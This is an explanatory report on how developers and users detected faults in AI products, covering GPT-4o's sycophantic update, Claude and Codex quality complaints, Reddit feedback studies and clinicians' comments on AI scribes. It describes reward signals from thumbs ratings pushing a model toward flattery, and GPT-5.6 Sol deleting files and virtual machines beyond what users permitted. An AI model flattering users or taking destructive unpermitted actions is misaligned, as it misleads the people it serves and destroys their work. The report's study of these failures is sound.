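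AI researchers call excessive flattery and agreement sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get something dangerous out of the model, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary people. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in a live comparison, known as an A/B test. Their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it suggested that they liked it.

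Only the expert testers, who chat with each model before release, had doubts. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes stronger doubts. Four of the employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. If the employees are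 right, testers caught the fault and the company overruled them, whereas OpenAI's account suggests that testers had only a vague unease while the figures were favourable. OpenAI admits that it should have paid closer attention.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and complaints began immediately. One person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When another said they had stopped taking medication to follow a spiritual journey, ChatGPT answered, "I'm so proud of you and I respect your journey," according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up'*.

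OpenAI took two days to detect the problem. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Withdrawing the new version took about two days in all.

### How approval became flattery

Users' ratings had probably helped cause the problem. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, the developer's software scores them using several "reward signals", and the model learns to produce answers that score higher. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

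Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If each signal counts for half, the frank answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. With these numbers, training favours flattery whenever thumbs make up more than a third of the total, even if nobody at the company wants that result.

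The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then took their approval in the test as a sign that the training had worked.

The complaints contained information that the ratings lacked. In their posts, users described a behaviour, compared it with the previous version and sometimes provoked it with a silly prompt. Anyone who saw several of their screenshots could tell that ChatGPT was praising everybody, which is hard to recognise from a single compliment.

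The complaints fixed only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, whose gains in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. Yet Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the March one. Users got the abrupt change reversed, but the milder flattery that preceded it remained, and OpenAI took months to address the emotional reliance that some people were slowly developing.

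OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over such problems, even when A/B tests look good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one earlier. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can find problems a company has neglected to test for, but weaker evidence that they find problems no tester could have thought of.

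### Faults that came and went in Claude

A fault that affects only some requests is harder to find than one that affects everyone, as the flattering update did. Anthropic learned this in August 2025, when users began to complain that its Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

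From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of these requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Once a conversation went to a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

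On August 25, a faulty configuration began making some models choose very unlikely words. The answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error. Another change deployed around the same time exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug could exclude the most probable next word from a model's options. An older workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt might then work once and fail the next time.

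Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. None of this revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach the right answer.

A benchmark can also miss a small fault because scores vary by chance. Suppose engineers run a 500-question test while 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. About four questions are affected, and even if the model gets all four wrong, its score falls by less than one percentage point. Chance alone can easily move a score of 80% on a test of that size by two points. But a programmer whose messages keep going to the wrong server may get bad answers all afternoon.

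The reports were hard to interpret too. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Each bug had different symptoms, and its frequency varied by platform. Some users had constant trouble while others had none. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

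Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read people's conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. If somebody wrote on a forum that Claude had become stupid, an engineer could not simply open that person's conversations to look for the fault. The rules protect people who ask Claude about their health or their marriage, so abandoning them would sacrifice a lot for faster repairs. A reporting button that lets users choose to send the conversation avoids most of this conflict between privacy and repair.

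Anthropic reversed the configuration that produced stray characters on September 2, after eight days. It deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4, 30 days after the error began, though the fix took another two weeks to reach every cloud platform. It removed the compiler bug from Claude Haiku 3.5 the same day. It then noticed reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and removed the bug from that model on September 12.

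Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of high demand. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but the bugs alone can account for the symptoms.

### The same complaint in 2026

Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, but users complained again the following spring. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems users described. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

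On March 4, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, less reasoning had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. These findings seem to have been accurate, but the tests could not measure which mattered more to users, who preferred better answers to faster ones. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, then restored the old default on April 7.

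A bug introduced on March 26 was more like the faults of 2025. Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every later turn too, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive.

The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. It caused problems only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated display change hid them in most of the sessions that staff tested. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10, 15 days after the release.

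On April 16, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Users' complaints then led engineers to run a broader set of tests and remove instructions one line at a time. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

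Anthropic gave most of the credit to people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. It also decided that more of its staff should use the public version of Claude Code.

### Complaints without a large fault

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI received very similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent. Public reports that it was performing worse increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15. On October 31, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

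For a week, a group of engineers did nothing but think of possible causes and test them. The company moved its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 switches that controlled optional features. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact machine that had produced the answer, and the engineers began to sort through more than 100 reports a day.

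OpenAI found several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company stopped using it. A bug could also make the model change language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of recent versions of the program and of two months of changes to its prompts showed no decline.

Some people may still have had worse results. When a session becomes too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. This happened in a growing share of sessions, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries rose. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools. A programmer who gave it larger jobs in October than in September could therefore have seen it fail more often, even though the model was the same.

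Chance could convince other users that a model has got worse when it hasn't. Suppose Codex succeeds at 80% of tasks every week, and 100,000 people each give it 20 tasks a week. A typical user will see four failures, but nearly 9,000 people will see seven or more. If a few hundred of them post about it, their sincere accounts will look like evidence of a decline. Rising expectations, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* proposed as an explanation for such complaints, would add to the effect.

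OpenAI was investigating its own product, and Anthropic's experience suggests that ordinary evaluations can miss an intermittent fault. OpenAI's findings are therefore good evidence against a large decline for all users, but weaker evidence against a serious decline for a few. The complaints alone revealed little, since people said much the same things about Claude in August as about Codex in October. Only the investigations showed that the Claude complaints came from a real fault in the service and the Codex complaints from a mostly mistaken belief about the model.

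### The files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted

Users are much less likely to be mistaken about losing most of their files than about a model getting worse. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026. Within days, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted that it had deleted almost everything on his Mac. The Indian Express (2026) also quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who said on July 13 that Sol had deleted his whole production database, and Joey Kudish, who had lost some files but had backups. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that Lemos had attributed Shumer's loss to overly broad permissions before something similar happened to him.

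In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) counted three developers making this accusation on July 15. OpenAI soon referred to "a handful of reports".

This time OpenAI had published a warning. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day of the release, reports results from a test of whether a model can work on code without overwriting someone else's changes. Sol scored 0.83, slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.88. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but it had trained Sol to be careful without them.

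OpenAI got a clearer sign from a simulation. It applied its replay method to internal programming sessions, running both models while another model imitated the files and tools. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission.

The system card also describes a case from OpenAI's own use of the model. A user allowed Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When Sol could not find them, it ran its cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

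OpenAI said that such behaviour remained rare in absolute terms and that users should supervise long tasks. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports rates of destructive behaviour of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, which it attributes to a June preview of the card.

The tests had revealed the tendency but not the particular mistake that caused most of the lost files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, had explained the mistake by July 16 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said most cases occurred when users gave Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can change, and without automatic review of risky commands. Sol tried to use the name $HOME for a temporary folder, but computers already use that name for the folder that holds a person's own files. When Sol cleaned up, it sometimes deleted the person's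 folder instead of the temporary one.

This fits Shumer's account better than Lemos's, because companies don't usually keep a production database in a developer's home folder. Lemos's loss may have had another cause.

OpenAI had therefore identified a cause within a week of the release. It promised to guide more users towards safer permission modes and to add safeguards. By August 20, Codex was checking the target of every deletion command and users could no longer switch on full access by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays reporting by The Decoder.

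The posts could not show how often Sol deleted files. OpenAI said that it happened "extremely rarely", as Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports, but outsiders did not know how many sessions ran with full access and no sandbox, which they would need to calculate a rate. Shumer's post also went viral, which may have prompted others to come forward. An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) made these few accounts seem more widespread by describing the incidents as affecting users "globally".

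The posts also could not show that Sol was more dangerous than other models. On OpenAI's forum, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student described losing 700 GB of files to Codex, which was running an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss in August 2026, when Claude was checking a script meant to prevent such deletions. Comparing models requires giving them the same work, as OpenAI did in its simulation.

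### What each method caught, and how early

| Fault | Evidence before release | Who was exposed | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Good test results, but uneasy expert testers | Everyone using the update | About 4 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | None | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first | 30 days |
| Claude's stray characters | None | A small share of users | 8 days |
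| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted | Everyone on the default setting | 34 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | None | Sessions left idle for over an hour | 15 days |
| Claude Code's shorter answers | None | Everyone using the new instructions | 4 days |
| Sol's file deletions | More harmful actions than GPT-5.5 in simulation | Mostly people using full access without a sandbox | Cause found within 7 days, repair reported within 6 weeks |

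Tests gave the earliest warning when the developer already knew what to look for. OpenAI had measured Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions before any customer lost a file, and complaints could not have revealed it that early. For three of the seven faults, though, someone inside the company had relevant evidence and the company released the model anyway. Better tests would not have helped much in those cases unless a bad result could also have stopped the release.

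Users were better at finding faults that appeared only in the finished product, under conditions that the company's staff rarely experienced. They found faults fastest when many people saw the same obvious symptom, as with the flattery. A few reports were enough to reveal a deleted home folder. Finding the misrouted requests took a month because the symptom was vague and most users never saw it.

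Users rarely identified the cause. For that, engineers needed examples they could reproduce, records of which machine had answered, or new tests.

These episodes cannot show whether testing or user reports find more faults, because companies seldom publish post-mortems on bugs they caught in their own testing. Most public cases are ones in which testing failed or the company ignored the test results.

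Reports can also improve the next round of tests. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged a factual error. It found that Sol repeated those errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall in the same conversations.

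## What systematic studies of user feedback have found

The complaints about GPT-4o, Claude and Sol became known because many people repeated them or a company investigated them. To learn what users ordinarily report, researchers have analysed all the feedback from one place over months or years. They have studied Reddit, a site of public discussion forums called subreddits, and doctors' comments on AI scribes.

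*Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, by Dai, Garcia and colleagues, covers the general ChatGPT subreddit, which opened the day after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers collected posts from December 2022 to November 2025, dropped those with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, and kept 137,154 posts by 89,346 people. Most people posted only once and 32 posted more than 50 times, so a few prolific writers can't account for the results. Jessica Dai also led the AIR proposal, and the study is partly meant to show that public feedback can work as an evaluation.

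### Turning posts into topics

Dai, Garcia and colleagues wanted the topics to come from the posts themselves, because searching for words such as "therapist" would find only topics a researcher had already thought of.

They began, as Clio does, by turning each post into a list of numbers, its embedding. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then rebuilt each embedding using only four patterns, known as features, from a fixed set of 128. Training adjusted the features to make the rebuilt embeddings as close as possible to the originals. Because of the four-feature limit, the most useful features are those that recur across many posts, and these often correspond to a topic a person would recognise.

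A user might write that ChatGPT helped them through a panic attack and that they now worry about who can read the conversation. Feature 12 might be strong in this post and others about mental health, while feature 40 might be strong in this post and others about data leaks. The features are only numbered at first, so a language model looks at examples of feature 12 and proposes a description, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the posts in which the feature appears.

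The k-means method in Clio would have to put this post under either therapy or privacy, whereas a sparse autoencoder can record both. Using one, the researchers found that 3.5% of posts about therapy also raised privacy concerns, compared with 1.6% of all posts.

The researchers discarded 42 of the 128 features because they were too general, too rare or about subjects such as image generation. For each of the other 86, a language model judged three times whether a post fitted the feature's description, and the researchers used the majority answer. When they repeated the first step with k-means, 83 of the 128 features had a single close counterpart. The topics are therefore probably not an artifact of the autoencoder, but this check does not measure how accurately the language model labelled each post.

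A language model can also propose the topics directly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used this approach on 363,000 Reddit posts about nine AI companies. The researchers divided the posts into 365 batches and had a model suggest themes for each. This produced 4,979 themes, including many duplicates ("Trust & Reliability" came up in 96 batches), which further processing reduced to 236. To reduce computation, the researchers compared each post only with themes from its own batch, so a post could lack a suitable label that came up only in other batches.

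### Matching a trend to a release

Once every post had its labels, Dai, Garcia and colleagues calculated each topic's share of the day's posts and smoothed it over 30 days. They then fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

share on day t = starting level + sum over releases of (change in slope × days since that release)

A release adds nothing to the sum until it has happened. Suppose the share of posts about therapy stays at 0.8% until May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, reaching 1.4% after six months. A line with one bend on that date fits exactly. The software adds another bend only if this improves the fit by more than a set amount.

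A bend might depend on a handful of unusual posts. To check, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the posts, allowing the same post to appear more than once in a sample, and refitted the line to each one. They call a bend stable if it appears in at least half of the refitted lines.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment to ChatGPT or companionship with it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month of the flattering update. Both trends bend upward at the release of GPT-4o, and the bend is stable, appearing in 79 of the 100 samples for therapy and 63 for attachment. Posts about AI consciousness bend upward at the next date on the list, July 30, 2024, when OpenAI released a more natural voice mode.

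Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, only 364 were about both. Among posts about therapy alone, 20% described a positive effect of ChatGPT on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Complaints that the model had recently got worse were more common in posts about attachment alone (6.6%) than in posts about therapy alone (1.0%).

The rise therefore does not measure how many users were harmed. Someone who writes that ChatGPT is more patient than their therapist may have found real help or may be putting off treatment they need, and the post alone rarely shows which.

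### What the trend can and cannot establish

Dai, Garcia and colleagues find it striking that so many emotional topics change direction around the same time, but they do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the changes. Their method lets the fitted line bend only at the twelve dates. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature on April 29, 2024, two weeks before GPT-4o, and that is not one of those dates. If memory had made ChatGPT a more convincing companion, the line would probably still have bent at GPT-4o.

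A topic's share can also rise because other topics decline. If ten of 1,000 posts are about therapy, their share is 1%. If programmers then move to a more specialised forum and 400 of the other posts disappear, therapy's share rises to 1.7%, though there are still only ten therapy posts. Programming did fall from 5.0% to 1.6% of posts, and education from 5.1% to 1.2%. But if this effect alone had raised therapy's share from 0.7% to 3.0%, more than three-quarters of all other posts would have had to disappear. The researchers also report that the total number of posts did not follow the same pattern as these topics.

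A harder problem is that people post about what seems worth telling others. The researchers suggest that posts about programming declined because using ChatGPT for it had become too routine to mention. Similarly, posts about therapy could have increased because more people used ChatGPT for it, or because those who did became more willing to say so. Evidence on actual use would help separate these two explanations. Dai, Garcia and colleagues cite a study of conversations that users had donated to researchers, which also found that emotional use grew over time.

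The researchers also don't claim to know how common emotional use is. They call people who post on the subreddit a "highly-imperfect proxy" for all ChatGPT users, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated.

### The complaints about GPT-5

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default model in place of GPT-4o. Between that day and August 14, the subreddit received 4,898 posts, about five times the usual number. Dai, Garcia and colleagues counted 1,332 that contained at least one of three complaints. In 598 posts, people expressed frustration with a version of the product. In 552, they objected to losing GPT-4o and control over which model they used, and in 370, they reported missing conversations.

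Of the 1,332 complaints, 406 (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, far above OpenAI's figure of 1.9% for ChatGPT messages. Both figures can be right, because the first covers complaints on one forum in one week and the second covers messages from ChatGPT users in general.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, 20,000 of them mainly for company, and its developer replaces the model. If one in 500 of those who use it for company posts a complaint, and one in 10,000 of everyone else does, the first group writes 40 complaints and the second writes 98. The 2% of users who use it for company would then write 29% of the complaints. They might post more because they lost more, because they were more used to posting, or because the change affected few other people.

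Dai, Garcia and colleagues treat the gap between the two percentages as some evidence of how much the change mattered to people, or at least of how much they felt it mattered. That is reasonable, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as emotional engagement. Only 164 of the 1,332 complaints (12%) also had the therapy or attachment label. The other 242 counted as emotionally engaged came from a finer sorting of the complaints: 73 posts that expressed grief about missing conversations, and 169 posts about GPT-4o's removal that either described something like companionship or criticised emotional limits on the models. A post from somebody who merely found GPT-5 too curt could fall into that last group.

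A comparison within Reddit still shows a clear difference, but a much smaller one than the sixteenfold gap between 30.5% and 1.9%. Therapy and attachment together never made up more than about 7% of the subreddit's posts, but they made up 12% of these complaints, so they were nearly twice as common among the complaints as in an ordinary month.

Two other studies of Reddit support the finding that the release upset people. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined threads about AI companionship before and after GPT-5. Posts reacting to changes in the model jumped at the release, while posts in which people shared pictures and stories of their companions fell sharply. The paper describes the jump as a sign, though not proof, that the update changed what people discussed. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts from before and after each release and found a backlash against GPT-5, followed by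 a recovery around GPT-5.1.

None of this establishes that the many users who said GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o were right. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and reported that no earlier published study was known to have measured it.

### Counting good and bad opinions

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also used a language model to classify each post about a single model as positive, negative or neutral. On a sample of 150 posts, its answers agreed fairly well with the majority view of three human readers (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Overall, 38% of posts were negative and 20% positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% to 27% over two years, and the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%.

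These figures show how people on Reddit felt about a company's models, which is only loosely related to how well the models worked. Sentiment toward Anthropic improved over a period that included August and September 2025, when three bugs were degrading Claude's answers. Discussion of xAI's Grok-3 was partly about politics and the company behind it. After DeepSeek released R1, the negative share of posts about the company rose by 16 percentage points, although people praised R1's engineering while complaining about censorship and unreliable access. An engineer would need those separate themes, because they couldn't tell from the overall score what to fix.

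### An alert in October 2024

Dai, Garcia and colleagues designed PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) to detect trends as they begin, which is harder than finding them in three years of data. It checks new posts every day in two ways.

PuLSE first checks whether its current topics still describe what people write. If the error in reconstructing new embeddings rises more than 5% above its starting level, PuLSE raises an alert and derives a new set of topics from all the posts so far. On the subreddit's history, this happened only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The last update dropped a topic about Google's Bard chatbot and added one about its successor, Gemini.

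The second check covers topics that an analyst has chosen to watch. PuLSE raises an alert when there is enough evidence that a topic has grown more than 5% above its earlier average. It uses a sequential test, which an analyst can consult every day while keeping the risk of a false alert below a fixed limit. The researchers set this limit at 10%. If the test's assumptions hold and none of the watched topics has really grown by more than 5%, the chance that PuLSE ever raises an alert about any of them is at most 10%.

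Watching more topics makes each alert slower, because the topics share the 10%. With 64 topics, each gets less than 0.2%, so PuLSE needs stronger evidence before it raises an alert. If an analyst had started the test on the day of GPT-4o's release and watched only the topic about relying on AI as a therapist or confidant, the alert would have come on October 20, 2024. With three topics, it would have come on October 29, and with 64, on December 16. Even the earliest date is five months after the release, partly because posts about therapy were rare, averaging about two a day over the three years.

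The quality of the topics made more difference than their number. The first set, built from posts up to March 2023, already included a topic for using ChatGPT as a therapist, but that topic never produced an alert. The researchers think it described later posts about therapy too poorly. In the set from September 2023, the nearest topic was medical and psychological advice, and the alert came between late November 2024 and late May 2025, depending on when the test began and how many topics it covered. Only the set from April 2024 gave an alert in October. An analyst who kept using the older topics could have learned of the trend after newspapers reported it.

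### Whether anyone would have acted

When the researchers picked the therapy topic by hand and ran PuLSE on old posts, they already knew that emotional use would become important. An analyst in 2024 would have had to pick the topic without knowing this. If she had also watched gratitude towards ChatGPT, she would have received an alert for it in late October too, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have thought it important. Posts about slow replies, error messages and missing conversations also increased over the three years. The 10% limit controls alerts about topics that have not grown, but it does not help an analyst decide which of the growing topics deserves attention.

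OpenAI was also partly aware of the problem. In August 2024, two months before the earliest alert, its safety report on GPT-4o included about 300 words on users becoming emotionally reliant on the model. Late that year, some news outlets wrote about chatbots as therapists. In August 2025, Sam Altman said the company had been tracking the matter closely "for the past year or so". If that is accurate, OpenAI began tracking it at about the time PuLSE would have raised its alert. It still released the flattering update in April 2025 despite its testers' unease.

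An alert from Reddit would therefore probably not have changed OpenAI's plans by itself. It could have mattered more to people outside the company, who had individual stories but no measure of the trend. A journalist or regulator with a graph showing dates could have asked OpenAI what its own records showed.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues claim only that the information was available to anyone who looked. They say nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, and they do not say what OpenAI should have done. Their results are good evidence that an outsider could have detected the trend in 2024. A better test of PuLSE's practical value is the website where they now apply it to new posts daily, because nobody yet knows which of its alerts will matter.

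### Doctors' comments on a scribe

Workplace comments can be far more specific than public forum posts. In the hospital study of the AI scribe Abridge, Dai, Huang and colleagues had only 467 comments from 55 physicians, but each was about a particular draft note the physician had just read.

They grouped the comments with BERTopic, a program that clusters embeddings and can leave out texts that fit no cluster. The first run left out 148 comments, nearly a third, although some of these clearly described safety problems. Some clusters were of little use for studying safety. One contained 22 comments praising the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome", and another held fragments such as "two things:". After the researchers removed such clusters and reran the program, every remaining comment fell into one of eight clearer groups.

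Medication errors were the largest group, at 18.5% of these comments. Another 59 comments were mostly about discussions that the scribe had recorded badly, for example by leaving out the risks of an operation or what the patient had decided. In 37 comments, the scribe had mixed people up, for example by recording a caregiver's medical history as the patient's. Physicians also reported diagnoses that the scribe had invented.

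The researchers call all 390 comments safety-related, but some are far more serious than others. A missing phone number for a sleep clinic counts as much as an invented diagnosis. So although medication accounts for 18.5% of the comments, its share of the dangerous errors could be much higher or lower.

The researchers also tried keeping at most ten comments from each physician, to limit the influence of the most prolific ones. This left 101 comments, and 21 of them were about medication, which was about the same share as before. This suggests that the finding does not depend on a few prolific writers. The group that probably reflects one sleep specialist also remained, which is not surprising because the researchers kept each prolific physician's ten most typical comments, and a sleep specialist's most typical comments are about sleep.

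The hospital system also surveyed physicians about AI scribes in general. Dai, Huang and colleagues analysed 428 answers from 279 physicians, 50 of whom used Abridge. Two people coded each answer separately, and a third helped them settle disagreements. Some physicians described invented examination findings and incorrect vaccination records. Others thought the scribe reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening.

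Both the survey and the comments indicate that the errors are real, but neither shows whether scribes make care more or less safe. Physicians may correct many errors without mentioning them. Those who distrusted the technology could decline to use it, so their views are missing from both sources. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would have to compare the scribes' notes with recordings of the visits and with notes doctors wrote themselves.

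### Following comments to a repair

The Abridge study sorted comments into groups but did not follow any of them to a repair. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical handled comments on its product Hyperscribe, which listens to a consultation and proposes entries for the patient's electronic record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. From September to December 2025, clinicians sent 107 comments, and Canvas linked each to a record of its internal investigation. Canvas funded the study and employs several of its authors.

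| Subject | Comments | Outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate entries in the record | 42 | 2 improvements, 2 requests for customisation, 2 explanations to the customer |
| Recording controls and workflow | 22 | 3 improvements, 2 requests for new features |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 5 explanations to the customer, 2 requests for customisation |
| Words attributed to the wrong speaker | 8 | 1 improvement |
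| Praise | 26 | None needed |

Some comments appear under more than one subject. An explanation to the customer means that Canvas judged the product to be working as designed and that the clinician had expected something else.

One clinician reported that when a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. Hyperscribe turns speech into text, picks out instructions from the text, and converts them into entries, logging each stage. The logs let engineers trace the mistake to vague wording in the prompt that told the model how to identify speakers. They rewrote the prompt and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. Comments about this problem then fell to two.

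Another clinician could not stop a paused recording without first resuming it, and Canvas redesigned the buttons. Its pre-release tests could not have found this fault, because they score the finished notes. Canvas runs every new version on 823 cases before releasing it, nearly all of them from real consultations. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 sets of scoring criteria for these cases, which took 919 hours.

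Between September and December, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% to 30%, and the share that were positive rose from 14.3% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that acting on feedback improved the product, but their test results suggest another cause. The median score was 84.0% at the start and 83.3% after three sets of changes to Hyperscribe's prompts and structure. It rose to 94.7% only when Canvas adopted newer versions of the underlying language models. Shah and colleagues also conclude that the better models improved quality more than the other changes did.

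The repairs could still have solved problems that the tests do not measure, such as those involving the pause button. But the monthly percentages are based on an average of only 27 comments each, and clinicians who disliked Hyperscribe may have stopped using it or stopped commenting. Without the number of consultations each month, the comments can't show whether errors became rarer.

Shah and colleagues also report few outcomes, although every comment was linked to an investigation. At least 81 comments were not praise, but the table lists only 19 outcomes, six of them improvements. Canvas has a further category for complex problems that need longer research. Shah and colleagues give the example of one patient's data contaminating another's record, with the cause still unclear. This is probably the most dangerous fault they mention, but their table lists no outcomes in that category. A clinic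 deciding whether to use Hyperscribe would need to know whether Canvas ever found the cause.

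## Inferring unequal harm from reports alone

A charity or regulator that collects complaints about a chatbot usually has only the complaints, whereas Canvas could trace a clinician's comment to a log of what its software had done. A regulator might hold 400 accounts of wrong medicine doses, 100 of them from people who write to the chatbot in Spanish. Because it knows nothing about the conversations that went well, it can't calculate how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong. With some assumptions, though, it may be able to show that Spanish-language users get wrong doses more often than the average user.

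### Comparing complaints with other complaints

Drug regulators often lack reliable counts of who took which drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) uses only reports, comparing the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular condition with the same share for all drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed it in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using the Yellow Card database of British reports of suspected drug reactions.

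The same calculation works for chatbots. In this invented example, an office has received 2,000 complaints about health assistants:

| | Wrong dose | Anything else | Total | Share about doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| All other assistants | 36 | 1,764 | 1,800 | 2% |

Wrong doses make up 10% of the complaints about Assistant A and 2% of the complaints about its rivals, so the PRR is 10% divided by 2%, or 5.

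Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the assistant and the subject of the complaint were unrelated. If they were unrelated, it would still exceed 4 by chance about one time in twenty. In the example it is about 42, so the office has a signal.

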